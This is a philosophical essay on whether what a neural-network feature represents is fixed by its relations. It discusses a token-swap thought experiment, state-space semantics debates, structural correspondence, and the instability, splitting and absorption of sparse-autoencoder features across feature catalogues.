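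## Whether what a feature represents is fixed by its relations

Researchers could agree on which directions count as features, and know every angle between them, without knowing what any feature represents. Perhaps what a feature represents is the part of its nature that relations don't capture.

### Vehicles and contents

On a paper map, the vehicle of a representation might be a blue line and its content, or what it represents, a river. Either can change without the other. Another map can show the same river as a dashed line, and a blue line on an underground railway map can stand for a train route.

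Interpretability papers sometimes switch between using "feature" for a vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, and for the content that the vehicle represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives examples from a well-known paper by Chris Olah and co-workers. They write that weights connect features, which implies that features are parts of the network. They also write that some neurons recognise "dog related features", where the word refers to parts of dogs.

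Williams and colleagues list several things that a vehicle's content might depend on: the inputs that affect the vehicle, the behaviour it produces, the training examples, and the other vehicles in the network. All of these involve relations, but only the relations to other vehicles could belong to the geometric profile.

The case for treating content as a hidden nature starts from Votsis's definition of a thing's nature as whatever an isomorphic description leaves out. The sand from the discussion of Newman fits the same table of numbers as a feature dictionary but doesn't represent anything, so the table must leave content out. This is a good argument that the pattern of angles doesn't determine content, but it doesn't show that content is intrinsic, because the table also leaves out the features' relations to text and to the world.

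### Swapping "red" and "blue"

We can test whether content is intrinsic by imagining two networks with the same vectors but different training texts. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and records the whole process, including the random starting weights and the order of the texts. It then swaps the words "red" and "blue" throughout the texts, so that they describe blue tomatoes and red skies. We can assume that each word is always a single token. The laboratory also swaps the two words' starting vectors, both the ones the model uses to read the words and the ones it uses to score them as outputs. Then it repeats the training with everything else unchanged.

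Wherever the first model received "red", the second receives "blue", but the vector is the same, so all the later activations are the same too. If the correct next word was "red" in the first run, it is "blue" in the second, and the second model gives "blue" the score that the first gave "red". Both models therefore make the same errors and receive the same adjustments. This is true at every step, so apart from rounding, the finished networks differ only in that the two words' vectors have changed places. Let π be the operation of exchanging the two words, and let *f* and *f*′ be the first and second networks, each of which gives a score to every possible next word. Then

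$$f'(\pi x) = \pi f(x)$$

For example, suppose the first network ends up with the vector (4, 3) for "red" and (−3, 4) for "blue", and its dictionary contains the direction (0.8, 0.6). The inner product of this direction with the vector for "red" is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, and with the vector for "blue" it is −3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 0. In the second network, "blue" has the vector (4, 3) and "red" has (−3, 4). The direction is still (0.8, 0.6), but "blue" now gives 5 and "red" gives 0.

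An engineer could produce the same behaviour without changing any weights by swapping two lines in the first model's vocabulary file, which matches each word to a row of numbers.

This direction has the same entries, norm and angles to other features in both networks. If the laboratory used identical computers, the memory cells that hold it could be in the same physical state. Since the feature can share all its intrinsic properties across the two networks and still respond to different words, which word it responds to is a relation between the feature and strings of text, not an intrinsic property. The causal profile includes this relation, but the geometric profile leaves it out.

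Unlike the pentagon of interchangeable features, this example doesn't depend on symmetry. In the first network, the feature for "red" is presumably closer to the features for tomatoes and fire engines than the feature for "blue" is, so the geometry distinguishes the two. But the geometry doesn't determine which string of letters activates each feature.

It is less clear whether the feature's content has changed. In the second network, the direction responds to "blue" but still lies near the features for tomatoes and fire engines. We could say that it now represents blue, because it responds to that word, or that it still represents red and the model resembles a person who learned English with the two colour words swapped. To choose between these answers, we need a theory of what gives a feature its content.

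### Churchland's state spaces

In the late 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, which he called its state space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes how the theory developed. In Churchland's early examples, each axis of the space measures how much of some property an input has. Colours, for instance, are points in a space whose axes stand for different ranges of wavelengths. Two activation patterns have the same content if they have the same value on every axis.

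Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this assumes what it should explain. Suppose two networks both produce the activation (0.9, 0.2), but the axes stand for redness and roundness in one and for sweetness and size in the other. The patterns have the same position but different contents. To know that two networks share a concept, we would first have to know that their axes represent the same properties. Fodor and Lepore called this "the old semantic identity problem back again". Two brains or networks may also have different numbers of units, in which case their axes can't be paired.

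Fodor and Lepore's other objection was that Churchland's theory implies *holism*, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. What you mean by "dog" would then depend on what you mean by "lightbulb". They thought this would make communication and language learning impossible, since no two people agree about everything.

Churchland revised his theory in 1998 so that content depends on where points lie relative to one another rather than to the axes, which means that rotating the space does not change content. In a trained network, inputs of the same kind usually produce activations that lie close together. Churchland treated the average of such a cluster as the *prototype* of its category, and argued that the distances between prototypes reflect how similar the categories are.

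On the revised theory, the feature in the red and blue example still represents red, because all its neighbours are in the same places. That answer is defensible, but it depends on our recognising those neighbours as tomatoes and fire engines, which we can't do from the distances alone.

### Comparing distances instead of axes

The revised theory also needed a way to compare the positions in one network with those in another. Laakso and Cottrell provided one in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and returned to it in a longer article, *Content and cluster analysis* (2000). They accept Fodor and Lepore's point that, on Churchland's theory, a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations. But they hold that it is possible to find out whether two networks contain the same relations.

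Their method is to give both networks the same inputs and measure the distance between every pair of activations in each. They then calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose that one network has two hidden units and another has three, and that they respond to three colours as follows:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Purple | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 7) |
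| Blue | (3, 4) | (1, 9, 7) |
| Red to purple | 3 | 6 |
| Purple to blue | 4 | 8 |
| Red to blue | 5 | 10 |

The networks' spaces have different numbers of axes, but every distance in the second is twice the matching distance in the first, so the correlation is 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space would not change the correlation.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded each sample in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three recorded how much light the sample reflected at 12 wavelengths, as decimals, as binary digits, or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth used only the digits of the sample's number in the list, which contained some information about colour because the list was ordered by colour.

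In one experiment, every network had three hidden units. In another, the number ranged from one to ten, but the networks with one or two failed to learn the task.

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, three hidden units | above 0.87 |
| Different light-based encodings, three hidden units | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, three to ten hidden units | 0.93 on average |
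| Light-based and list-number encodings, second experiment | about 0.3 |

These results show that networks with different starting weights and different numbers of units can arrange their activations in very similar ways. In the second experiment, the correlation between distances in the hidden layer and distances in the input averaged only 0.23 for the light-based encoding and 0.33 for the list numbers, so the networks weren't just copying their inputs.

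The evidence about different "species" is weaker. Before any training, the decimal and bump encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so these species already encoded their inputs similarly. When the encodings were very different, as with the list numbers, the networks agreed less in the first experiment and poorly in the second. Laakso and Cottrell suspect that agreement was poor in the second experiment because they trained the networks for less time.

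Townsend later extended the method to many more networks. The networks that sorted colours arranged them consistently, in a way that matched human judgements. But networks that recognised faces could arrange the faces differently from one another. Networks can therefore succeed at the same task with different geometries.

Neuroscientists use a similar method to compare networks with brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) explain in *Representational Similarity Analysis* that comparing dissimilarities between activity patterns avoids the difficulty of deciding which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of the brain recordings. However, two systems can have similar distances between their activity patterns without working in the same way, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have drawn incorrect conclusions about mechanisms from such comparisons.

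### What the labels contribute

Laakso and Cottrell's method depends on knowing which input produced each activation. They assume "labeled points", each named after its stimulus. Without the labels, we wouldn't know which distance in one network to compare with which distance in the other.

The red and blue example shows how much the labels matter. Suppose "red", "tomato" and "blue" lie along a line at positions 0, 1 and 5 in the first network. The second network has the same three positions, but with "blue" at 0 and "red" at 5.

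| Distance | First network | Second, labelled by word | Second, labelled by original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" to "tomato" | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "blue" to "tomato" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| "red" to "blue" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with first network | | −0.04 | 1 |

The two networks seem to have nothing in common if we label each activation with the word that produced it, but they are identical if we use the word that had that position before the swap. We can't determine from the distances which labels to use. Later methods, such as vec2vec, can sometimes match the points of two models without labels, but they would match the positions in these two networks perfectly and so couldn't detect the swap.

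Fodor and Lepore were right that a position along unnamed axes has no definite content, and Churchland in effect concedes this in his revision. Laakso and Cottrell showed that we can compare two state spaces without first matching their axes, which Fodor and Lepore had denied. But to make the comparison, Laakso and Cottrell had to use relations between activations and inputs, which belong to the causal profile. If "relations" means only distances, their results don't support the claim that relations fix content.

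### Similar and identical contents

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that even if we could measure how similar two contents are, similarity could not replace sameness of content. For example, "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on his deathbed is similar to being dead, but it would not make the sentence true.

They make the same point about explaining behaviour. Someone who wants a diamond may refuse an imitation, even though it is very similar to a real one. A landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, and part of the purpose of thinking is to notice the difference. Two things that are merely similar are similar in some respect, and it can matter which.

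Fodor and Lepore also think that similarity can't explain how the meanings of words combine into the meanings of sentences. A word has to contribute the same meaning to every sentence that contains it, but similarity doesn't always carry over from one pair of things to the next. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't similar to explosions in either respect.

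Laakso and Cottrell's partial answer is that points in two networks represent the same thing if they have the same distance relations. This is a condition for sameness, not just similarity, but real networks rarely meet it exactly. An average correlation of 0.93 shows that two arrangements are similar, but we would still need a threshold for counting them as the same.

The objection matters for features because researchers' labels are usually specific. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents that bridge, it doesn't represent the nearby Bay Bridge, even though the two are similar and texts often mention them together. A feature for both bridges might have almost the same angles to the other features. To decide between the two labels, researchers look at how the feature responds to texts about each bridge, not at whether its position resembles that of a known feature.

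### Relations that mirror the world

Distances inside a network can match distances in another network, and they can also match relations in the world. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether this second kind of match could give a language model's internal states their content. A *structural correspondence* exists when we can pair internal states with things in the world so that the relations among the states have the same pattern as the relations among the things.

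The best-known example is the *place cells* in a rat's brain. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another strongly, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal.

Mostafa Abdou and co-workers compared the activations that colour words produce in three language models, including BERT, with a standard map of how alike colours look to people. Words for similar-looking colours tended to produce similar activations, even though the models were trained only on text. The match was modest but statistically significant.

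Williams is interested in such cases because of an argument that a model trained only on text can't represent anything but text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. They argue that the octopus would still have no idea what a coconut was, because it has only encountered signals. A structural correspondence might connect a text model's internal states to coconuts or colours even if the model has had no direct contact with them.

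However, structural correspondences are too easy to find, which was Newman's point against Russell. Williams therefore agrees with most defenders of this approach that a correspondence can give a state its content only if the system *exploits* it. This has two parts:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing has to respond to the internal relation. Suppose that a person's neurons differed slightly in colour, and that their shades happened to match some pattern in the world. The shades still wouldn't represent the pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.
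- **Success relevance.** The system's success at its tasks has to depend on how closely the internal relation matches the outside one. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match wouldn't help the frog to catch anything.

There is some evidence that language models are causally sensitive to relations between their representations. Jack Merullo and co-workers studied prompts that give the capital of France and then ask for the capital of Poland, and found that certain layers add a vector that changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in a prompt about China tended to move the model towards "Beijing", and in one about Somalia towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this is at most part of how the model finds capitals. Williams suggests that the model may compute and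 reuse the offset between a country and its capital, which would make that relation causally important and not just visible to researchers.

### Text or the world

Success relevance is harder to show, because a language model's internal relations might match the statistics of text instead of the world. People use the words "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that partly reflect how the colours look. A model that tracked only this usage would therefore match the colours too, by accident. We have to know what counts as success to decide which match the model exploits.

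Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a short time, hardly anybody hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next word, since most people would still write "Warsaw".

To decide which task a model has, Williams adapts an idea from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who looks at what made a behaviour persist. Frogs snap at small, black, flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually food, so a frog that swallows a flying speck of dirt has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, a model trained only to predict text has the task of producing likely words, because training rewarded nothing else. If human raters then reward it for honest and helpful answers, it can acquire the task of saying what is true.

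One objection to this step is that raters reward what they believe, whether or not it is true. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". Williams could reply that frogs also depend on an imperfect sign, because not every black speck is a fly. As long as raters are usually right, and this helps to explain which answers survive, the truth of the answers has shaped the model.

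Even a model whose task is to predict text could exploit a match between its activations and the world. For example, it might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what a writer with poor geography would say. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits this match or a match with word statistics, using cases where the two differ. Australia and Nigeria, for instance, may be mentioned more often with Sydney and Lagos than with their capitals. Researchers would adjust the activations to match the real capitals more closely, and separately to match the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved the model's performance more.

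Yida Chen and co-workers have done part of this. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models. When they pushed an activation away from a city's correct position, the model became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it towards the correct position helped only slightly. Williams points out that they scored the answers for factual accuracy, although both models had learned only to predict text, and that they didn't test whether the activations match word statistics instead. The experiment therefore shows that the models use something correlated with location. This is a good reason to take the proposal seriously, but it doesn't settle what the activations represent.

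Williams's account also gives an answer to the red and blue example. Before any human feedback, the second model's task is to predict texts in which tomatoes are blue. If it exploits any match with real colours, the match pairs its feature for "blue" with the colour red, since those texts use "blue" where ordinary English uses "red". If raters who speak ordinary English then repeatedly mark "tomatoes are blue" as false, training would gradually change how the model uses the word, and could also change the match that explains its success. The feature's content would then depend on which stage of training had shaped the behaviour.

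### Which profile includes content

The geometric profile doesn't specify what a feature represents. The two networks with exchanged words have the same geometry but respond to different strings, so anyone who infers this from the geometry has already used labels from outside it.

The causal profile includes much more, because it covers which strings and images activate a feature and what the feature does. If a feature represents only a pattern in text, such as a closing bracket, the causal profile may be enough to fix what it represents. It isn't enough if the feature represents a particular object in the world, as we can see by adapting Hilary Putnam's 1975 argument about the word "water".

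Suppose a distant planet has an exact duplicate of San Francisco, where people have written the same texts about their own bridge. A laboratory there trains an exact duplicate of Claude 3 Sonnet and finds a duplicate of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The same strings and pixels activate both features, and both have the same effects. But if the feature on Earth represents a bridge in California, its duplicate represents a bridge on the other planet. If an earthquake destroyed only the distant bridge, the sentence "The bridge is still standing" would be true when the model on Earth produced it and false when its duplicate did.

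Some philosophers reply that there is also a *narrow* kind of content, which the duplicates share and which explains why they behave alike. Narrow content would be fixed by the causal profile, and researchers who only want to predict a model's outputs may need nothing else. But an output is usually true or false because of a fact about a particular bridge, city or person, so content in the ordinary sense requires the wide profile, which adds the feature's relations to training data and to the world.

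If Williams is right that content depends on training history, researchers could have complete access to a network and still not know what its features represent. Two networks could have identical weights but different histories, and no experiment on the weights would tell them apart. But a laboratory can keep records of its training data and feedback, which would often remove this ignorance, whereas no record could remove the ignorance of fundamental properties that Lewis describes.

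Even the wide profile may not fix a single content. A frog's brain state could represent flies, food or small black things, and philosophers still disagree about which. The feature for the bridge might likewise represent the bridge, texts about the bridge, or a typical tourist's idea of it. An intrinsic property of the vector couldn't settle the question by itself, because vectors with identical intrinsic properties can respond to different words and belong to networks with different histories. If the wide profile leaves two contents equally good, it is more likely that the feature has no single definite content than that it has one its relations don't reveal.

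## What a catalogue of features records

Interpretability researchers publish catalogues of features, with one entry for each feature in a dictionary. Neuronpedia, a public website, collects entries for many models, and some laboratories publish their own. If a feature consists only of its relations, an entry that listed them all would be complete. But real entries leave out a great deal, and two researchers who catalogue the same network can produce different lists of features.

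### One entry, field by field

Templeton and colleagues' description of the Golden Gate Bridge feature covers most of what a catalogue entry usually contains.

| Field | For the bridge feature | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A list of numbers, one for each axis | Relations to the network's axes |
| Nearest neighbours | Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio | Geometric profile |
| Activating texts | Passages about the bridge in several languages | Causal profile |
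| Output effects | When clamped, the model describes itself as the bridge | Causal profile |
| Label | "Golden Gate Bridge" | Wide profile |

The direction does not exactly fit any of the three profiles. Its label also goes beyond the activating texts, because it names a bridge rather than a set of strings.

Some catalogues also link features to one another. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries on two embedding models. In one dictionary they found 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features, including a chain from "Music" to "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". They found the pairs by checking which features tend to be active on the same texts, so the links depend partly on the choice of texts and belong in the wide profile. If a researcher clamped one feature and saw another change in a later layer, that link would belong in the causal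 profile.

A language model usually writes the labels, and researchers then score them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The score, between 0 and 1, measures how well the label separates the two groups. In dictionaries with 32,768 features, the average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a typical label is informative but rough.

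These scores test a label only against the texts that activate the feature, not against the feature's effects. They also can't distinguish "the Golden Gate Bridge" from "texts about the Golden Gate Bridge", because both labels predict the same activations. A higher score doesn't always mean a better dictionary. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained some dictionaries on random samples of activations and others on samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The dictionaries trained on varied samples generally had worse reconstructions, but their labels scored better in 79% of comparisons.

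### Whether a full entry is possible

A computer can calculate all 33,554,431 of the bridge feature's cosines with other features, but the feature's causal profile is too large for any catalogue to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of only ten tokens, and the profile also covers what happens when a researcher sets the feature to any strength on any of them.

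Researchers with the model's weights can compute any item in a feature's causal profile when they need it, although nobody will ever write out the full profile. In the same way, a person who can multiply doesn't need a table of every product.

This may not satisfy someone who wants to understand the feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already know a network's arithmetic exactly and still don't understand the network. An entry is useful because it condenses the profile into a few examples and a label, which requires leaving things out.

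The wide profile is harder to complete even in principle, because it includes facts about training and the world that nobody can compute from the weights.

### The same network with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose tested how much a sparse autoencoder depends on its random seed, the number that determines its starting weights. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed.

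Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners. They did this twice, once with the decoder's directions and once with the encoder's weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

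Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short strings inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other dictionary might never have known the first feature could be found.

Later work gives more favourable results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because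 Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder's directions. More training reduced the unstable share to around 8%, where it levelled off.

The unstable features also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features were active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The labels differed too, with "substring" appearing in 39% of those for unstable features but only 11% of those for stable ones.

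Yet the unstable features were not just noise. Individually they failed to reappear, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that one dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains

$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right),\quad \left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right)$$

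Each list consists of three perpendicular directions that together span three-dimensional space. But no direction in one list has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the lists would share no features under a threshold of 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding into a small region is enough to make features unstable, though the instability in GPT-2 may also have other causes.

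The amount of training data also affects which features appear. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens, using Gemma 2 2B and the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. With one common design, 2% of the features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. At 50 million tokens, the reconstructions were close to those of the 500-million-token dictionary. Two dictionaries can therefore be almost equally good at reconstruction while listing mostly different features.

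### Splitting and absorption

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used two methods to test whether any size gives a complete list of basic units. The first method inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of them improved the smaller dictionary's performance, so it had been missing information. The second method trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary instead of on activations. Many of those directions were combinations of features like those in a smaller dictionary, which Leask takes as evidence that these directions aren't basic.

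This second result is less decisive than it seems, because a direction built from others can also be used to build them. The direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, 1), but (0, 1) is also 1.25 times (0.6, 0.8) minus 0.75 times (1, 0). To decide which directions are basic, we need a further rule, such as allowing only positive amounts or preferring the list that uses the fewest features per activation.

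Peng and colleagues found a clear case of *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. They looked for features that respond to inputs beginning with "a". The table shows how often the broadest of these features was active on inputs with four different beginnings.

| Features in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
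| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had largely replaced the broad feature. The largest dictionary still had these narrow features, but the broad feature had returned.

*Absorption* is a related problem, in which a broad feature does not activate because a narrower one already covers the case. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with "L" that might not respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. The training penalty on feature strengths helps to explain this. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0), everything else about lions has the direction (0, 1), and the word "lion" produces the activation (1, 1). Using both features at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single "lion" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives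 the same activation at a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. The autoencoder can therefore lower its penalty by mixing "starts with L" into the lion feature.

A catalogue could then be misleading even if every example in it were correct. A reader who saw that "lion" didn't activate the "L" feature might conclude that the network didn't represent the word's first letter, when another feature in the catalogue represented it.

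Peng and colleagues think that features stop splitting once a dictionary is large enough. They suppose that activations really are sums of a limited number of basic features, which they call atoms. A small dictionary merges atoms that often occur together, and a large enough one separates them. In their tests, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. The "a" feature also no longer split when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at a time as the largest one.

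These results don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose. Most of a small dictionary's features may also appear in larger ones, even if two large dictionaries differ in many of their other features. But Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they say the same tests still need to be done on the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature.

Their theory also implies that a catalogue's "nearest neighbours" field may reflect the dictionary more than the network. On this account, the features for the bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio point in similar directions because each contains the same San Francisco atom. If the dictionary allowed more features to be active at once, it would separate out that atom, and the three directions would become less similar. Nobody has shown this for Claude. But among 231 pairs of features for related prefixes such as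 "ap" and "ad", the median cosine fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 features to 0.008 in one of about 131,000.

### The unexplained part of the activation

Even a stable dictionary doesn't reproduce activations exactly. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues compared left 10% to 17% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the Claude dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues left up to 35% unexplained.

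Explaining more can make a dictionary less repeatable. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of features that could be active at once from 32 to 80, the unexplained share fell from 14% to 10%, but the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. They could avoid this trade-off by building a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across many runs and briefly retraining it.

The unexplained percentage doesn't measure how much the missing part matters. Suppose one coordinate of an activation varies between −10 and 10 and another between −1 and 1. A dictionary that ignored the second coordinate would leave only about 1% of the variation unexplained. But if a later part of the network used only the second coordinate, the dictionary would have missed everything that part depended on, and no feature's entry would record the omission.

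### What happens when a feature joins the list

Suppose a feature is nothing more than its full profile, including its angles to every other feature in the dictionary. If a laboratory adds one feature, the bridge feature's profile grows from 33,554,431 cosines to 33,554,432. Strictly speaking, the bridge feature has become a different feature, and so has every other feature. This is the holism that Fodor and Lepore objected to in Churchland's theory of concepts. Two dictionaries that differed by one feature would then have no features in common.

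The natural response is that nothing has happened to the bridge feature. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, but this could have happened without any change in her. Philosophers call this a mere *Cambridge change*. They usually distinguish such changes from real ones by saying that the person's intrinsic properties stayed the same. Someone who thinks that features have no intrinsic properties needs another way to draw the distinction.

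We can use similarity instead of identity to track features across dictionaries, but a match doesn't prove that there is one feature and not two. A profile with one extra cosine among 33 million is almost exactly the old profile, so we could count the features as the same for practical purposes. Researchers do something like this when they use a threshold of 0.7. But a threshold can't define identity, because A can be similar to B and B to C without A being similar to C, as in Fodor and Lepore's leopard example. If three directions lie in a plane at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.77, but the first and last have a cosine of only 0.17.

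We could instead count only some relations, defining each feature by its angles to the stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues identified. A new rare feature would then not change the identity of existing features. The stable features are a more reasonable choice than most because they keep reappearing. But which features count as stable depends on the threshold and the type of autoencoder, so a feature's identity would still depend partly on how researchers chose to look for it.

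It seems better to define a feature by its relations to the network than by its relations to the rest of the dictionary. Adding an entry to the dictionary doesn't change the network's weights, the inner product of the bridge direction with any activation, or the effect of adding the direction to that activation. These relations can stay the same even if the feature has no intrinsic properties, so a structuralist can say that changing the dictionary didn't change the feature.

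Some information in current catalogues would have to change to fit this definition. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each text. Suppose the limit is two, and three features have strengths of 5, 3 and 2 on some text. The autoencoder keeps the 5 and the 3. If a researcher adds a feature with a strength of 4, the feature at 3 is switched off and the text drops off that feature's list of activating texts, even though nothing in the network has changed. A catalogue could avoid this problem by recording the inner product of the feature's direction with the activation, which doesn't depend on the other entries.

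Retraining the network itself would raise a similar problem, since it would change all the relations at once. This is less worrying, though, because cataloguing a network doesn't change it, and few people expect a feature to stay exactly the same when the network around it changes.

A weakness of the definition is that every direction, even one chosen at random, has relations to the network. These relations alone therefore don't explain why the catalogue should include the bridge direction but leave out most others.

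### Whether the entries are the network's own units

Sceptics doubt that the network itself singles out the features in the catalogue. One reason is that the same activation can have more than one decomposition, as *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* points out. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is either 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas raises the broader worry that a complicated invertible transformation can make a network's features unintelligible without changing what the network does.

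*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) offers one answer to Srinivas. According to the results it draws on, networks trained to classify inputs recover the hidden factors behind their data up to a linear transformation. If so, training rules out most of the complicated transformations, and sparse coding can then look for the right directions. This depends on the data having such factors.

Peng and colleagues address the problem of multiple decompositions more precisely. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* atoms from a dictionary of *M*, and that small combinations of atoms never come close to cancelling out. They prove that no other dictionary meeting the same condition can reproduce the activations with fewer than *K* features at a time. Any dictionary with fewer than *M* features must use at least 2*K* of them on some activation. Only the original atoms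 achieve both a dictionary size of *M* and a maximum of *K* features at a time. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use *K* or more features at a time.

The proof also needs the strengths of the atoms to vary independently, which may be its weakest assumption. Suppose there are three atoms for colours and three for shapes, and each input has one colour and one shape. These six atoms can represent every input, with two active at a time. If every atom is always either off or at strength 1, a dictionary with nine entries, such as "red square" and "blue circle", can represent the same inputs with only one active at a time. But if redness and squareness can each be stronger or weaker, the nine entries are no longer enough, because a strongly red, faintly square input isn't a multiple of an ordinary red square.

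Even where the atoms exist, the theory doesn't always determine their directions. Suppose that a narrow feature is active only when a broader one is, as "Jazz" might be with "Music". If *a*₁ is the broad direction, *a*₂ the narrow one, and *c* any positive number, then

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + c z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - c\,a_1)$$

For example, let the directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths 2 and 3, and let *c* = 0.5. The left side gives (2, 3), and the right side gives 3.5 × (1, 0) + 3 × (−0.5, 1), which is also (2, 3). Both versions use the same number of features and activate them on the same texts, but the cosine between the two directions is 0 in one version and −0.45 in the other. The catalogue would list the right activating texts either way, but the angle would depend on which version the autoencoder learned.

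Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't by itself show that there are no atoms. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to training, which can settle on many solutions that aren't the best. There could be one best dictionary that different runs fail to reach. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data will come to share the same features if training finds the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. Sceptics doubt the second condition.

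Some of what a network has learned may also not be stored in features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, thought it should get its queen out early. The program contained no such rule, and the tendency came from many other steps working together. A language model could likewise follow a rule of grammar without having a direction that represents the rule. A researcher might then keep enlarging the dictionary in search of a feature that doesn't exist, and a large enough dictionary might even produce one by memorising examples. This limits what a catalogue can cover, but it doesn't undermine entries with strong evidence.

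Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there must be one correct list of features. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only true way to divide up an animal. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only for people who expected a single decomposition, and researchers should judge a dictionary by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe the features as a useful way of dividing activation space, not as a list of what the model truly uses.

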